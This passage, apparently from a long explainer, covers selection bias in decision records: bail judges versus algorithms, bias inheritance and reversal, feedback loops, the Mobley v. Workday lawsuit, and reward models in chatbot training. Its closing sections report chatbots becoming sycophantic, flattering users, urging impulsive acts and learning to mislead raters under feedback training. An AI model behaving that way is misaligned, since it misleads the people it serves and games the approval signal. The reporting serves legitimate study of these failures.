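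*Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data* (Rambachan and Ludwig, 2024) applied the test to the 25 judges with the most cases, who together decided 243,118. Between 20% and 32% of the judges (five to eight people) made detectable mistakes about missed court dates, depending on which features could affect a judge's preferences. When a new arrest counted the same as a missed court date, at least 64% of the judges made detectable mistakes. When judges could weigh missed court dates, violent crimes and other crimes separately, at least 20% did.

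The worst mistakes all involved defendants in the lowest or highest fifth of predicted risk. Where the researchers could measure the error, judges had reacted too little to the difference between safe and risky defendants. For defendants in the middle of the risk range, the test detected no mistakes by any judge. A company that wants to limit its staff's discretion might therefore start with the cases where its model predicts the lowest or highest risk.

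These figures are much lower than those from Kleinberg and colleagues' simulation, in which the risk model did better than all of the 25 busiest judges. The simulation assumed that detained defendants resembled released ones with similar files, whereas Rambachan's test counts only errors that unrecorded information could not explain. A judge who passes may therefore still predict badly. Judges may also fail because they have an aim that the researchers did not list. If judges are reluctant to jail parents, for example, and parents are also more likely to miss court, this leniency could be counted as prediction error.

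### Judges who do better than the algorithm

An average can hide a few decision-makers who improve decisions by departing from the file. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, looked for such people among bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city, who see an algorithm's risk scores and recommendation before each decision. Their data cover 62 judges and 37,855 cases from 2016 to 2020. Judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release someone and 54% of the recommendations to detain.

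The researchers compared the misconduct rate among each judge's released defendants with the rate expected if the algorithm had released the same share of people. Misconduct meant missing court or being arrested again. This comparison does not penalise a judge for being more lenient than the algorithm's designers.

Evaluating the algorithm requires outcomes for people whom it would release but the judge detained. The city assigned judges to cases almost at random within each shift, so all judges faced similar defendants. For everyone below a given risk score, the researchers plotted the judges' misconduct rates against their release rates and extended the line to a release rate of 100%. The end of that line estimates the misconduct rate if the algorithm released everyone below that score.

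On average, the judges' releases led to misconduct rates 2.4 percentage points higher than the algorithm's. An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and 69% did worse than they would have by choosing at random. The second estimate is rough, with a standard error of 14 points. Both estimates depend on extending the line correctly, but when it was extended only as far as the most lenient judge, at least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025), the article published later, reports the same main result, with 10% of judges doing better than the algorithm.

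Luck does not seem to explain the differences between judges. When the researchers split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half and allowed for sampling error, performance in the two halves had a correlation of 0.64.

#### What the better judges used

Angelova and colleagues repeated the predicted-judge test separately for judges with at least a 90% probability of being worse than the algorithm and for all other judges. Both groups overrode the algorithm about equally often and for defendants with similar files. The models trained on each group's decisions had nearly identical misconduct rates. But the better judges outperformed the model trained on their decisions, while the weaker judges did worse than theirs.

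An organisation therefore cannot match the better judges' results by training a model on their decisions alone, because their advantage comes from information the file omits. The size of that advantage is uncertain. The researchers grouped the judges by their results, so chance would produce some of the gap between each group and its model.

The weaker judges put more weight on details that predicted little, such as an out-of-state address or a missing telephone number. They also reacted more to recent events. After another judge's defendant was arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, their release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while the better judges' rate did not measurably change. In a survey, the better judges said they gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources.

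The better judges were also 9 percentage points more likely to set drug or alcohol conditions and 13 percentage points more likely to require supervision before trial. Some of their success may therefore come from helping people stay out of trouble rather than from predicting who would. That would be a reason to keep these judges, but not evidence that they know more about risk.

### Doctors and other experts

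In a 2022 study of testing for heart attacks, Mullainathan and Obermeyer compared emergency doctors' decisions with a model's predictions and found two kinds of error. Doctors tested many patients with a low predicted risk, who gained little from it, and left untested many with a high predicted risk, some of whom later became seriously ill or died. An incentive to order too many tests could explain the first error but not both. The researchers also used differences in how often doctors on different shifts ordered tests, which helps make up for the missing results of untested patients. They concluded that doctors used too simple a picture of risk and gave too much weight to obvious symptoms such as chest pain.

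Studies that Angelova and colleagues cite from other fields had mixed results. Hiring managers who often overrode test-based recommendations ended up with worse hires. Most departures from guidelines for treating atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, had no measurable justification. But doctors and their close relatives followed medication guidelines less often than other patients did, perhaps because they knew when an exception made sense. Radiologists given an algorithm's predictions became no more accurate on average unless they also received information about the patient's context.

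### What to check in a new setting

An organisation whose decision-makers receive comparable cases can run the predicted-judge test on its own records, and the decision-makers sometimes do better than the model. Suppose one loan officer approves the 500 applicants with steady jobs from the earlier pool of 1,000 identical forms. A more lenient officer with the same kind of pool approves those 500 and 250 of the others, and 175 of the 750 borrowers default. Because the forms are identical, a model of the officers' decisions gives every applicant the same score. Using it to cut the 750 loans to 500 therefore removes loans at random and leaves about 117 defaults, compared with 50 among the strict officer's 500 loans. This lender should keep its officers' discretion or add employment to the form.

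It takes many cases to tell which reviewers' overrides are worth keeping. The judges in Angelova and colleagues' study had about 610 cases each. At that number, sampling error alone would give a typical judge's misconduct rate a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, while the average gap between judges and the algorithm was only 2.4 points. The researchers say most of their estimates are too imprecise to identify individual judges reliably. An organisation whose reviewers handle a few dozen cases each may be able to tell whether overrides help on average, but not which reviewers' overrides do.

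Whether decision-makers know more than the file shows also depends on how much the file contains. New York's files listed the charge and the defendant's criminal history in detail, so the model already had much of the information that predicts missed court dates. A loan officer can add far more when the form leaves out employment. As Ludwig and Mullainathan point out, newer models can also use text, speech and video, so they may now be able to use information once available only to the person in the room.

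Some of what decision-makers know is already written down. In the mid-Atlantic city, judges usually decided before the hearing, based on a written report that included details the algorithm did not use. An organisation could add such details to its data and ask staff to record a reason and a prediction whenever they override a recommendation. It could then check those predictions against outcomes, at least for the cases that went ahead.

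## Whether a model inherits or reverses the bias of past decisions

Some models trained on biased decisions are biased in the same way, as many people expect, a belief often summed up as "bias in, bias out". Others trained on the same record rate a group more favourably the more prejudiced the decision-makers were against it. The difference comes mainly from the choice of label and from which cases enter the training data.

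### Amazon's recruiting tool

The usual example of inherited bias is a tool that Amazon built to score job applicants. *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), a Reuters report, is based on accounts from five anonymous people familiar with the project. From 2014, a team built 500 models, each for one kind of job and location. The models learned from résumés sent to Amazon over ten years, mostly by men.

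By 2015 Amazon had realised that its recruiting tool was not treating men and women equally for technical jobs. The tool penalised résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and marked down graduates of two women's colleges. It also favoured verbs that were more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured". Amazon edited the models to ignore the terms it had found, but this did not guarantee that they would not discriminate in other ways. The tool also often recommended unqualified people. Amazon had disbanded the team by early 2017. It said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations.

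Dastin does not say what label the models learned to predict. It could have been whom Amazon hired, how well those people performed, or how closely an applicant resembled earlier applicants. In the last case, the bias may have come from who applied rather than from recruiters' decisions. St George's is a clearer example of inherited prejudice, because Franglen is known to have fitted his program to the panel's gradings.

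### A stricter bar for one group

*Bias In, Bias Out* (Rambachan and Roth, 2020) uses a formal model to test the common belief that a model trained on biased decisions inherits their bias. When the formal model is applied to lending, a loan officer estimates each applicant's chance of repaying, q, from the application form and from unrecorded information. The officer approves anyone whose q reaches a threshold, but sets a higher threshold for one group. Economists call this *taste-based discrimination*, because the officer acts as if lending to that group carried an extra cost.

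Now take members of that group whose forms are identical, and suppose the officer becomes more biased and raises their bar further.

1. The officer now rejects the people whose q lies between the old bar and the new one, and still approves everyone above the new bar.
2. The newly rejected people had a lower q than everyone who is still approved. Removing them raises the average repayment rate among approved members of the group.
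3. A model trained on the outcomes of approved cases learns this average, so its prediction for the group rises. Its prediction for the other group stays the same, because that group's bar has not moved.
4. A model of the officer's decisions learns the share of the group that the officer approves, which falls.
5. A model that counts rejections as failures learns the share that the officer approves and that also repays. This falls too, because some of the newly rejected people would have repaid.

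If nobody's q lies between the two bars, nothing changes. Rambachan and Roth call the result in the third step *bias reversal* and the results in the last two *bias inheritance*. The officer's bias causes reversal by skewing the sample and inheritance by making the labels wrong.

The prediction of the outcome model has two parts:

E(Y | X, D = 1) = μ + E(q − μ | X, D = 1)

Here μ is the true repayment rate for everyone in the group with the same form. The second part is how far the repayment rate of approved applicants exceeds μ because the officer used unrecorded information to select them. A stricter bar increases this part, which makes the prediction more favourable and less accurate.

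Suppose two groups each have 1,000 applicants, whose forms are identical apart from the group. In each group, 250 people have a 95% chance of repaying, 250 have an 85% chance and 500 have a 50% chance. The officer can tell which applicants have which chance, and approves the best 500 in group A but only the best 250 in group B.

| What the model learns from | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| The outcome, on approved cases only | 90% repay | 95% repay |
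| The decision, on all cases | 50% approved | 25% approved |
| The outcome, with every rejection counted as a failure | 45% repay | 24% repay |
| True repayment rate | 70% | 70% |

If the officer had used the same approval threshold for both groups, each model would have scored the two groups equally. The 5-point advantage that the outcome model gives group B therefore comes entirely from the officer's prejudice against that group.

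None of these models is fair or accurate. If the lender has money for 1,000 loans, the outcome model would give them all to group B, while the other two would give them all to group A. In each case 700 borrowers would repay, compared with 900 if an officer approved the best 500 in each group. Reversing the bias doesn't necessarily help group B, since 300 of its members would take on loans they could not repay.

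The theorem also applies when the officer favors a group. If the officer sets a lower bar to help the group, its approved members will repay less often on average, and a model trained on their outcomes will rate the group lower.

### Searches on New York's streets

Rambachan and Roth illustrated their result with records from New York City's stop, question and frisk programme, under which police stopped and searched people on the street. A biased officer sets a lower bar for searching Black people, so the records contain more search outcomes for them. If the officer searched every Black person but only unusually suspicious white people, the searches would find contraband at the true rate for Black people but at an inflated rate for white people. A model trained on those searches would then overestimate the risk for white people only.

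The records cover more than 350,000 searches from 2008 to 2013. The researchers used those of Black and non-Hispanic white people, and added different amounts of bias:

1. On one part of the data, they trained a model to predict whether a search would find contraband. It used the person's race, age, gender and build, the time and place, and the officer's stated reason for the stop.
2. In the remaining data, they kept the half of the searches that passed a cut-off on this prediction and treated the rest as if they had never happened. By changing the cut-offs for each race, they varied the share of the kept searches that involved Black people from 80% to 95%.
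3. They hid the officer's stated reason, which now served as unrecorded information, and trained new models on the altered record.

As the bias increased, the model trained on the outcomes of the kept searches placed fewer Black people in the riskier half. The model that predicted the search decision and the model that treated unsearched people as carrying nothing both placed more Black people there.

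The simulation shows that reversal can be large enough to see in realistic data. The researchers generated the biased decisions according to their theory, so the simulation does not show that New York's police discriminated in this way.

### When reversal fails

The bias reversal depends on the officer having useful unrecorded information about both groups. If the officer chose at random within each group, approving 500 people in group A and 250 in group B, the outcome model would correctly predict 70% for both, neither inheriting nor reversing the bias.

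The officer may also know one group better than the other. Suppose the officer still picks the best 500 applicants in group A, but chooses 250 from group B at random because they cannot judge that group's applicants. The outcome model then predicts 90% for group A and 70% for group B, so it favours group A even though the two groups are equally good. Rambachan and Roth acknowledge that their conclusions may not hold if discrimination comes from stereotypes or from noisier judgements about one group.

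Reversal can provably survive random errors if the errors meet certain distributional conditions and are unrelated to the outcome and to the officer's unrecorded information. Kleinberg and colleagues found that when judges in New York's bail courts departed from their usual pattern, they did more harm than good, so there may be little useful information there to produce a reversal.

The outcome also has to be measured without bias. Suppose the two groups are job applicants, and "repaying" means doing the job well. If managers wrongly give poor reviews to a fifth of the good workers in group B, the group's recorded success rate falls from 95% to 76%, below group A's 90%. Rambachan and Roth's theorem does not cover outcomes mismeasured in this way. They give the example of police who fabricate evidence against Black people or ignore evidence against white people.

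Reversal also becomes unpredictable if the model can't identify which group a person belongs to. If nothing in the file indicates group, the model in the lending example would predict a 92% repayment rate for everyone. If the file contains partial clues, such as a postcode, a stricter standard for group B can change the predictions for members of group A who share those clues.

### Fairness corrections made on selected data

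A developer might try to make a lending model fair by requiring it to accept the same share of applicants who would repay in each group. But the developer can see who repays only among applicants who received loans. Nathan Kallus and Angela Zhou studied this problem in 2018 using New York's stop-and-frisk records, and showed that a model corrected on selected data can remain unfair to the same groups in the whole population. They called this *residual unfairness*.

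For example, suppose that 600 people in each of two groups would repay, 300 with strong forms and 300 with weak ones. The officer approves all 600 in group A, but in group B approves only the 300 with strong forms and 100 of those with weak ones. A model that accepts everyone with a strong form would treat the groups equally, accepting half of those who would repay in each.

| Good applicants accepted by the model | Group A | Group B |
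|---|---|---|
| Before the correction, as measured on past loans | 300 of 600 (50%) | 300 of 400 (75%) |
| After the correction, as measured on past loans | 300 of 600 (50%) | 200 of 400 (50%) |
| After the correction, among all good applicants | 300 of 600 (50%) | 200 of 600 (33%) |

The past loans make the model look biased in favour of group B, so the developer rejects a third of that group's strong applicants. The test now shows equal treatment, but the correction puts group B at a disadvantage. This kind of constraint can repair wrong labels when the errors are spread evenly across a group's good cases. Here it does harm because the missing cases are mostly those with weak application forms.

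### Discrimination in bail algorithms

The economists David Arnold, Will Dobbie and Peter Hull have measured discrimination while accounting for missing outcomes. They ask whether white and Black defendants who would behave the same way if released have the same chance of release. Comparing release rates alone would not show this, because the groups might differ in how often they would miss court or commit crimes.

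In the lending example with two groups of 1,000, about 450 approved applicants in group A repaid, and about 238 in group B. The record lacks only the share of each group's applicants who would repay if approved. If the lender learns that this share is 70% in both groups, it can calculate that the officer approved 64% of the good applicants in group A (450 of 700) and 34% of those in group B (238 of 700). For bail, the researchers estimate the corresponding number from the nearly random assignment of defendants to stricter and more lenient judges.

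*Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2022) found that about two-thirds of the gap between white and Black release rates in New York City came from judges' unequal treatment of defendants with the same potential for misconduct. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2020) measured algorithms in the same way and found that one recommended release 8 percentage points more often for white defendants than for Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct. This accounted for 77% of the racial gap in its recommendations. A simpler algorithm, modelled on a widely used risk assessment tool, discriminated to a similar degree.

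These findings are compatible with bias reversal. Rambachan and Roth compare models trained on more and less biased decisions, and do not claim that either treats people equally. An algorithm can also discriminate because of its features, regardless of its labels.

*Building Nondiscriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2025) traces the problem to features that differ between groups even among people who would behave the same way. Suppose that, among defendants who would return to court, Black defendants have three past arrests on average and white defendants have two, because police patrol Black neighbourhoods more heavily. An algorithm that counts arrests will treat these Black defendants as riskier. The paper's method measures such differences and removes them from the features before making predictions. The paper reports that the new algorithms eliminated this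 discrimination in New York's data and predicted misconduct more accurately, because the method also corrects for missing outcomes.

The method uses each person's race to make the adjustment, which the law may not allow. Rambachan and Roth also note that using race can reduce an algorithm's discrimination. The method would not correct a biased outcome, such as new arrests that partly reflect where police patrol.

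### Retraining on the model's own approvals

Once a lender uses a model, its approvals become part of the next training record. Suppose the lender in the two-group example uses the model of the officer's decisions and approves every form with a predicted approval rate of at least 40%. The model predicts 50% for group A and 25% for group B, so the lender approves everyone in group A and nobody in group B. This turns the officer's preference into a complete ban on group B. If the lender trains the next model on these new decisions, the predictions become 100% for group A and 0% for group B.

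The outcome model, by contrast, approves everyone in both groups if the lender needs 80% of borrowers to repay. The lender then sees that only 70% repay. These new outcomes, which include 600 defaults, correct the model's excessive optimism, but excessive pessimism would not be corrected in this way.

#### Patrols that find more crime where they look

In 2018, Danielle Ensign and co-authors described a similar loop in predictive policing. The software sends patrols to places with the most recorded crime, the patrols record the crimes they find there, and these records determine where the next patrols go.

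Suppose two districts have the same amount of crime, and each patrol has a 50% chance of finding a crime in either district. By accident, the record starts with 60 crimes in one district and 40 in the other. If the software sends the next 100 patrols to the district with the higher count, they find about 50 crimes there, and the record becomes 110 to 40. Dividing the patrols in proportion to the record is less extreme but does not remove the error. Sixty patrols find about 30 crimes in the first district, 40 patrols find about 20 in the second, and the record becomes 90 to 60, the same ratio as before.

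The mistake is to count crimes without allowing for how much the police patrolled each district. Dividing the crimes found by the number of patrols gives 50% for both districts. This correction works as long as some patrols still visit both districts, but it does not help if officers treat the same behaviour as a crime in one and ignore it in the other.

#### Applicants who adapt to the model

Some organisations reduce human labelling by using the current model to label training data for the next one. Xie and Zhang (2024), in *Automating Data Annotation under Strategic Human Agents*, studied what happens when applicants also adapt to the model, for example by preparing their college applications to meet last year's standard. They assume that these changes make applicants more likely to be qualified.

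In one illustration, a college starts with two qualified and two unqualified people in its training data. Four new applicants adapt to the model. Three of them are now qualified, but the model labels all four as qualified. The college adds these four cases to its training data, along with two human-labelled cases, one qualified and one not. The share of positive labels rises from 50% to 70%, so the next model accepts more people, applicants adapt again, and the cycle repeats.

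Xie and Zhang prove that, under their assumptions, the expected acceptance rate rises every round. If human labels are scarce enough compared with the model's own, the model eventually accepts everyone. In their experiments, acceptance tended towards 100% on many data sets when there was one human label for every 20 from the model. But the share of applicants who are actually qualified can fall after the first round of adaptation, because fewer people need to improve and those who do need to improve less.

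This loop makes the model too generous, whereas retraining on the officer's decisions shut out group B. The errors persist in both cases because the new labels contain no independent evidence about the applicants. The researchers also find that imposing common fairness rules in every round may not help the disadvantaged group in the long run.

### The case against Workday

The most advanced public legal test of these ideas is *Mobley v. Workday*, a lawsuit about hiring software in federal court in San Francisco. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday in February 2023 after more than 100 unsuccessful applications to employers that used its software. The plaintiffs allege that Workday's AI tools disadvantage Black applicants, women, people over 40 and people with disabilities.

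The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) summarises two of the allegations about models that learn from past approvals. One is that Workday's algorithms learn only from an employer's existing staff. The other is that one tool, the Workday Assessment Connector, detects when an employer disfavours candidates from a protected group and then recommends fewer of them. If that is true, the tool would create a feedback loop like the one that shut out group B.

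Workday disputes these claims. It told the court that the Connector only gives employers access to other companies' AI features, but presented no evidence for this. In a statement to Fortune (2025), it said its tools compare the qualifications in an application with those the employer wants, and do not use or identify characteristics such as race, age or disability.

#### What the court has decided

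The court has so far ruled on which claims against Workday can proceed and who can join them, and has not found that the company's tools discriminate. It rejected the claim that Workday intended to discriminate but allowed claims of *disparate impact*, where a practice looks neutral but disproportionately harms a protected group.

In May 2025, Judge Rita Lin provisionally allowed applicants over 40 to bring their age claims together. The plaintiffs needed only substantial allegations, not proof, that they were in a similar position. The direct effect of the ruling was to let them notify other applicants. In June 2026, according to Insurance Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), she let claims under California law go ahead. She also kept a claim that Workday's software screens out people with disabilities through indirect signs such as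 gaps in employment. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had not followed the procedure for adding it.

The plaintiffs asked in September 2026 to proceed as a class action. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that Workday opposed this on 10 November and asked the judge to break up the group bringing age claims, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI features scored most of them, and that employers make the decisions. Workday also says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data did not include it, and gave no opinion on causation. The hearing on both requests is due on 9 March 2027.

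Workday also points out that the plaintiffs describe the same results, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This similarity is weak evidence that the features had no effect. Columbus' BIN 1230 (2026), in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*, cites the plaintiffs' figures that applicants sent more than 356 million applications through Workday's recruiting software in 2024 and employers made more than 27 million offers. At that rate, about 92% of applications lead to no offer, so a few people's experiences would not reveal a moderate difference between the two groups of employers. Because rejection is so common, a long run of rejections is also weak evidence that the software discriminates.

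#### What would settle the question

Whether to expect inherited bias depends on how the tools work, which is still in dispute. A model that looks for applicants who resemble existing staff uses past hiring decisions as its label, so it would tend to inherit the employer's preferences. A model that predicts performance among people already hired could reverse those preferences if managers judged performance fairly. A tool that only matches skills to a job posting might do neither, but it could still disadvantage people through features such as employment gaps.

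Workday says it tests its products to confirm that they do not harm protected groups. But the plaintiffs will not be able to examine its bias-testing data, because a judge ruled in June 2026 that attorney-client privilege protects it, according to Law360's timeline of the case, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

Public oversight has not filled this gap. New York City's Local Law 144 regulates automated hiring tools, with penalties of up to $1,500 a day per violation. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, notes that a state comptroller's audit in December 2025 found fault with the city's enforcement of the law. Because the audit concerned enforcement, it is not evidence about whether any particular tool copies recruiters' choices.

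An audit of the tools would need more than selection rates. In the two-group lending example, comparing approval rates would reveal the officer's bias, since the officer approved 50% of one group and 25% of the other. But the outcome model would pass the same check because it approves everyone, even though its predictions were 20 points too high for group A and 25 points too high for group B. An auditor could discover those errors only by learning how some rejected applicants would have turned out.

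## Ratings and preferences as approval decisions

Companies that build chatbots train them partly on people's opinions of their answers. A paid rater may read two answers to the same question and pick the better one, or a user may press a thumbs-up button. Both are approval decisions, and developers hope that people approve of answers that are correct and helpful. This method, called *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, became widely known through ChatGPT and is now one of several stages in training a language model.

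### From comparisons to a score

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes three steps. The developer first trains a language model to follow instructions. People then compare answers, and the developer uses their choices to train a *reward model* that can score any answer. Finally, the developer trains the language model to write answers that score highly.

A reward model is usually a language model altered to output a single number. Developers normally fit it with the *Bradley-Terry formula*, which turns the scores of two answers, r₁ and r₂, into the chance that a rater prefers the first:

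P(first preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(r₂ − r₁))

If the answers score 2 and 1, the formula gives a 73% chance that the rater chooses the first. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same result, because only the difference matters. For each comparison in the training data, the penalty is −log(P), where P is the chance the reward model gave to the rater's actual choice. Here the penalty is 0.31 if the rater chose the first answer and 1.31 if the rater chose the second. If 73 out of 100 raters choose the first answer, the total penalty is lowest when the scores differ by about 1. The reward model therefore learns how often people choose each kind of answer, so it is a model of the judge, like the models Goldberg built of his psychologists.

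In the last step, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model. With this penalty, as Christian, Thompson and colleagues explain in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026), the ideal result is

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(β × score)

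where β is larger when the penalty is weaker. Suppose two answers were equally likely before training and score 2 and 1. With a β of 1, the trained model would choose the first over the second 73% of the time, just as raters do. With a β of 3, it would do so 95% of the time, even though a quarter of raters disagree.

### What a rating records

The parts of a lending record have counterparts in a record of rated answers, with one large gap.

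| Part | Loan application | Chatbot answer |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded features | The form | The prompt and the answers |
| Unrecorded information | What the officer learned in conversation | What the rater knew, checked or felt |
| Decision | Approval or rejection | A preference or a thumbs-up |
| Recorded outcome | Repayment, for approved applicants | Usually none |
| Intended outcome | Creditworthiness | A correct or helpful answer |

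Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish between whether an answer is correct, whether a person with limited time judges it correct, and what score a model of such judgements gives it. Training raises the score directly, but improves correctness and human approval only to the extent that they rise with the score.

Rejected answers are better documented than rejected loan applicants, because a rater reads both answers before choosing. But a lender eventually learns whether its approved borrowers repay, while a chatbot's developer seldom learns whether the advice worked, even when the user liked it. Weighting and comparisons of lenient and strict judges both need outcomes for some cases, so they are hard to apply here. The closest parallel is Goldberg's suicide prevention centre, where the psychologist's ratings were the only labels.

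*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, found that some users sent partners or relatives messages the chatbot had drafted, then returned to say they regretted it. Such cases were very rare, but the researchers could detect regret only if the user mentioned it in the same conversation. They also found that conversations that risked distorting users' beliefs or taking decisions out of their hands received a higher than usual share of thumbs-ups.

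### Which prompts, which answers and which users

Although raters judge every answer they see, selection still determines what they see and who does the rating.

Prompts reflect what people were asking when the developer collected the data. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes 15 versions of a social chatbot that Meta developed between January 2024 and April 2025, with new comparisons arriving in batches. A reward model trained on data up to September 2024 matched raters' choices in 61% of comparisons from interactive chats in its latest batch, but in only 50–51% in the next three batches, which is no better than guessing.

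The answers people rate come from the models available at the time. As training changes a language model, it may start to write answers unlike any that have been rated, and lenders face the same lack of overlap. This seems to have happened with the chatbot's twelfth version. The reward model trained on users' conversations scored its answers above the previous version's an unusually high 71% of the time. But in a live test the new version attracted almost no additional users, and those who used it did so 2.9% less. A second reward model, trained on the company's internal conversations, had scored the new version higher only 44% of the time. The developers now treat a large gap between the two reward models' results, or a win rate above 65%, as a warning.

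If a reward model scores a good kind of answer too low, the error may never be corrected, because the language model stops writing such answers and people no longer rate them. Similarly, a lender that wrongly rejects everyone in a group may never discover its mistake.

The third selection is by users, most of whom never rate anything. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied the heart-shaped "Love" reaction in Meta's chatbot, which users add to about 0.1% of messages. These reactions are most common in emotional conversations, recommendations and personal writing, and people often use them to say goodbye. The researchers trained a reward model to predict the reactions and labelled every message without one as a negative example. This is the same shortcut as counting rejected loan applicants as defaulters, since most users who leave no reaction have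 expressed no opinion. Users rarely add the reaction to justified refusals, so the reward model sometimes gave those refusals low scores.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily, a behaviour researchers call *sycophancy*. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

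The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial individually. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It says user feedback probably made the problem worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and so did its A/B test, in which a small group of users tried the new model while the company tracked their ratings, preferences and usage. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but none of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because the users who had tried it seemed to like it. The A/B test was poorly suited to detecting sycophancy because it partly measured the same kind of approval that the update had been trained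 to win. St George's made a similar mistake when it judged its program by how well it matched the selection panel.

OpenAI completed the release on 25 April. Two days later it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on 28 April it began restoring the earlier version. It then added tests for sycophancy, promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, and said behaviour problems could now block a launch even when A/B tests looked good. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback, and OpenAI promised there to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher whose reaction appears in *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem*, thinks using thumbs-up data at all is risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong.

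OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not publish separate measurements for each change, so it is unclear how much the thumbs-up data contributed. The experiment by Han and colleagues is more informative because they trained three versions of a model that differed only in the weight given to predicted Love reactions.

| Weight on Love reactions | Change in Love reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
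|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase means that about 128 in every 100,000 messages received a heart instead of 100. The model became less helpful, as judged by a reward model trained on expert ratings, and its safety score fell. It became more cheerful, asked about half as many follow-up questions, and sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to users who were still talking. In the training data, messages with "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart. If that was still true after training, the extra goodbyes account for only about 7% of the increase in hearts, so most of it probably came from the change in tone.

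### How much noise the ratings contain

People's preferences between two answers can be very weak. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to choose between pairs of chatbot answers and then explain their choices. In 200 cases, the explanation page showed the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen. They missed 91% of these swaps, and some praised the answer they had just rejected. This suggests that many people had no firm reason for choosing as they did. It does not mean that 91% of preference labels are wrong, because the swap came after the choice and the page did not show the two answers side by side.

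The participants agreed with the existing labels for these pairs only 56% of the time. The data set's creators had found 63% agreement between their own choices and their raters'. If two people are equally accurate and err independently, 63% agreement means each is right about 75% of the time, so about a quarter of the labels would be wrong. This assumes that one answer in each pair really is better.

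Wu then swapped labels at random before training to measure how much noise a reward model can tolerate. For a small model, swapping 16% of the labels halved the average difference between the scores of preferred and rejected answers. Halving it for a larger model took 33%. Accuracy, the share of pairs in which the model scores the preferred answer higher, fell slowly at first, dropping 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels swapped.

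This follows from the formula for uniform noise. Suppose 73% of raters prefer the first of two answers, so that their scores differ by 1. If a fifth of the labels are swapped at random, the recorded share falls to 64% and the score difference to about 0.57, but the first answer still scores higher. A developer who checks only accuracy may therefore miss a large loss of signal. In Wu's experiment with half the labels swapped, picking the highest-scoring answer was no better than picking at random, but the highest score still rose as Wu gave the model more answers to choose from.

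The effect of label errors also depends on which pairs are mislabeled. When Wu swapped the labels of the 30% of pairs with the closest scores, 40% of the small model's preferences reversed, compared with 23% when the clearest pairs were swapped. People are also most likely to be unsure about close calls.

#### Testing with noisy labels

*CharacterFlywheel* found that label noise did more harm in testing than in training. Three people judged each pair of answers. The researchers trained one reward model only on pairs where all three agreed, and another on every pair, using one randomly chosen person's judgement. On test pairs where the judges were unanimous, both models were right about 71% of the time, compared with 67% before training. But on test pairs labelled by one random person, the first model showed no improvement and the second gained only about one percentage point. A developer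 who tested only on single labels could have concluded that the training had failed.

#### Inconsistent raters who lean one way

Inconsistent ratings can lean in one direction, in which case they don't average out as random noise does. In *Position* (2026), Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues examined two public data sets in which the same people had rated identical or very similar material more than once. One person rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions. Another gave a harm rating of 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls, and 0 to the same request in different words.

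Raters who were more consistent than average gave harm ratings about 13 points higher than the rest. Removing the least consistent raters changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

It is unclear whether the new verdicts are better, because a rater who gives almost everything a score of 90 will look very consistent without paying much attention. Ghafouri and colleagues say that nobody yet knows whether removing inconsistent raters improves reward models. They also found that demographic, political and psychological traits did little to predict who would be inconsistent, so developers cannot easily screen for it in advance.

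#### Tired or distressed raters

A rater's mood or workload might also affect their choices. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) proposes a way to audit this. Suppose 60% of rested raters prefer a calm, measured answer to an emotional one, but 40% of distressed raters do. If 80% of the ratings come from distressed raters, the calm answer wins only 44% of the time, and the reward model learns to score it lower. Collecting more ratings under the same conditions would not correct this bias.

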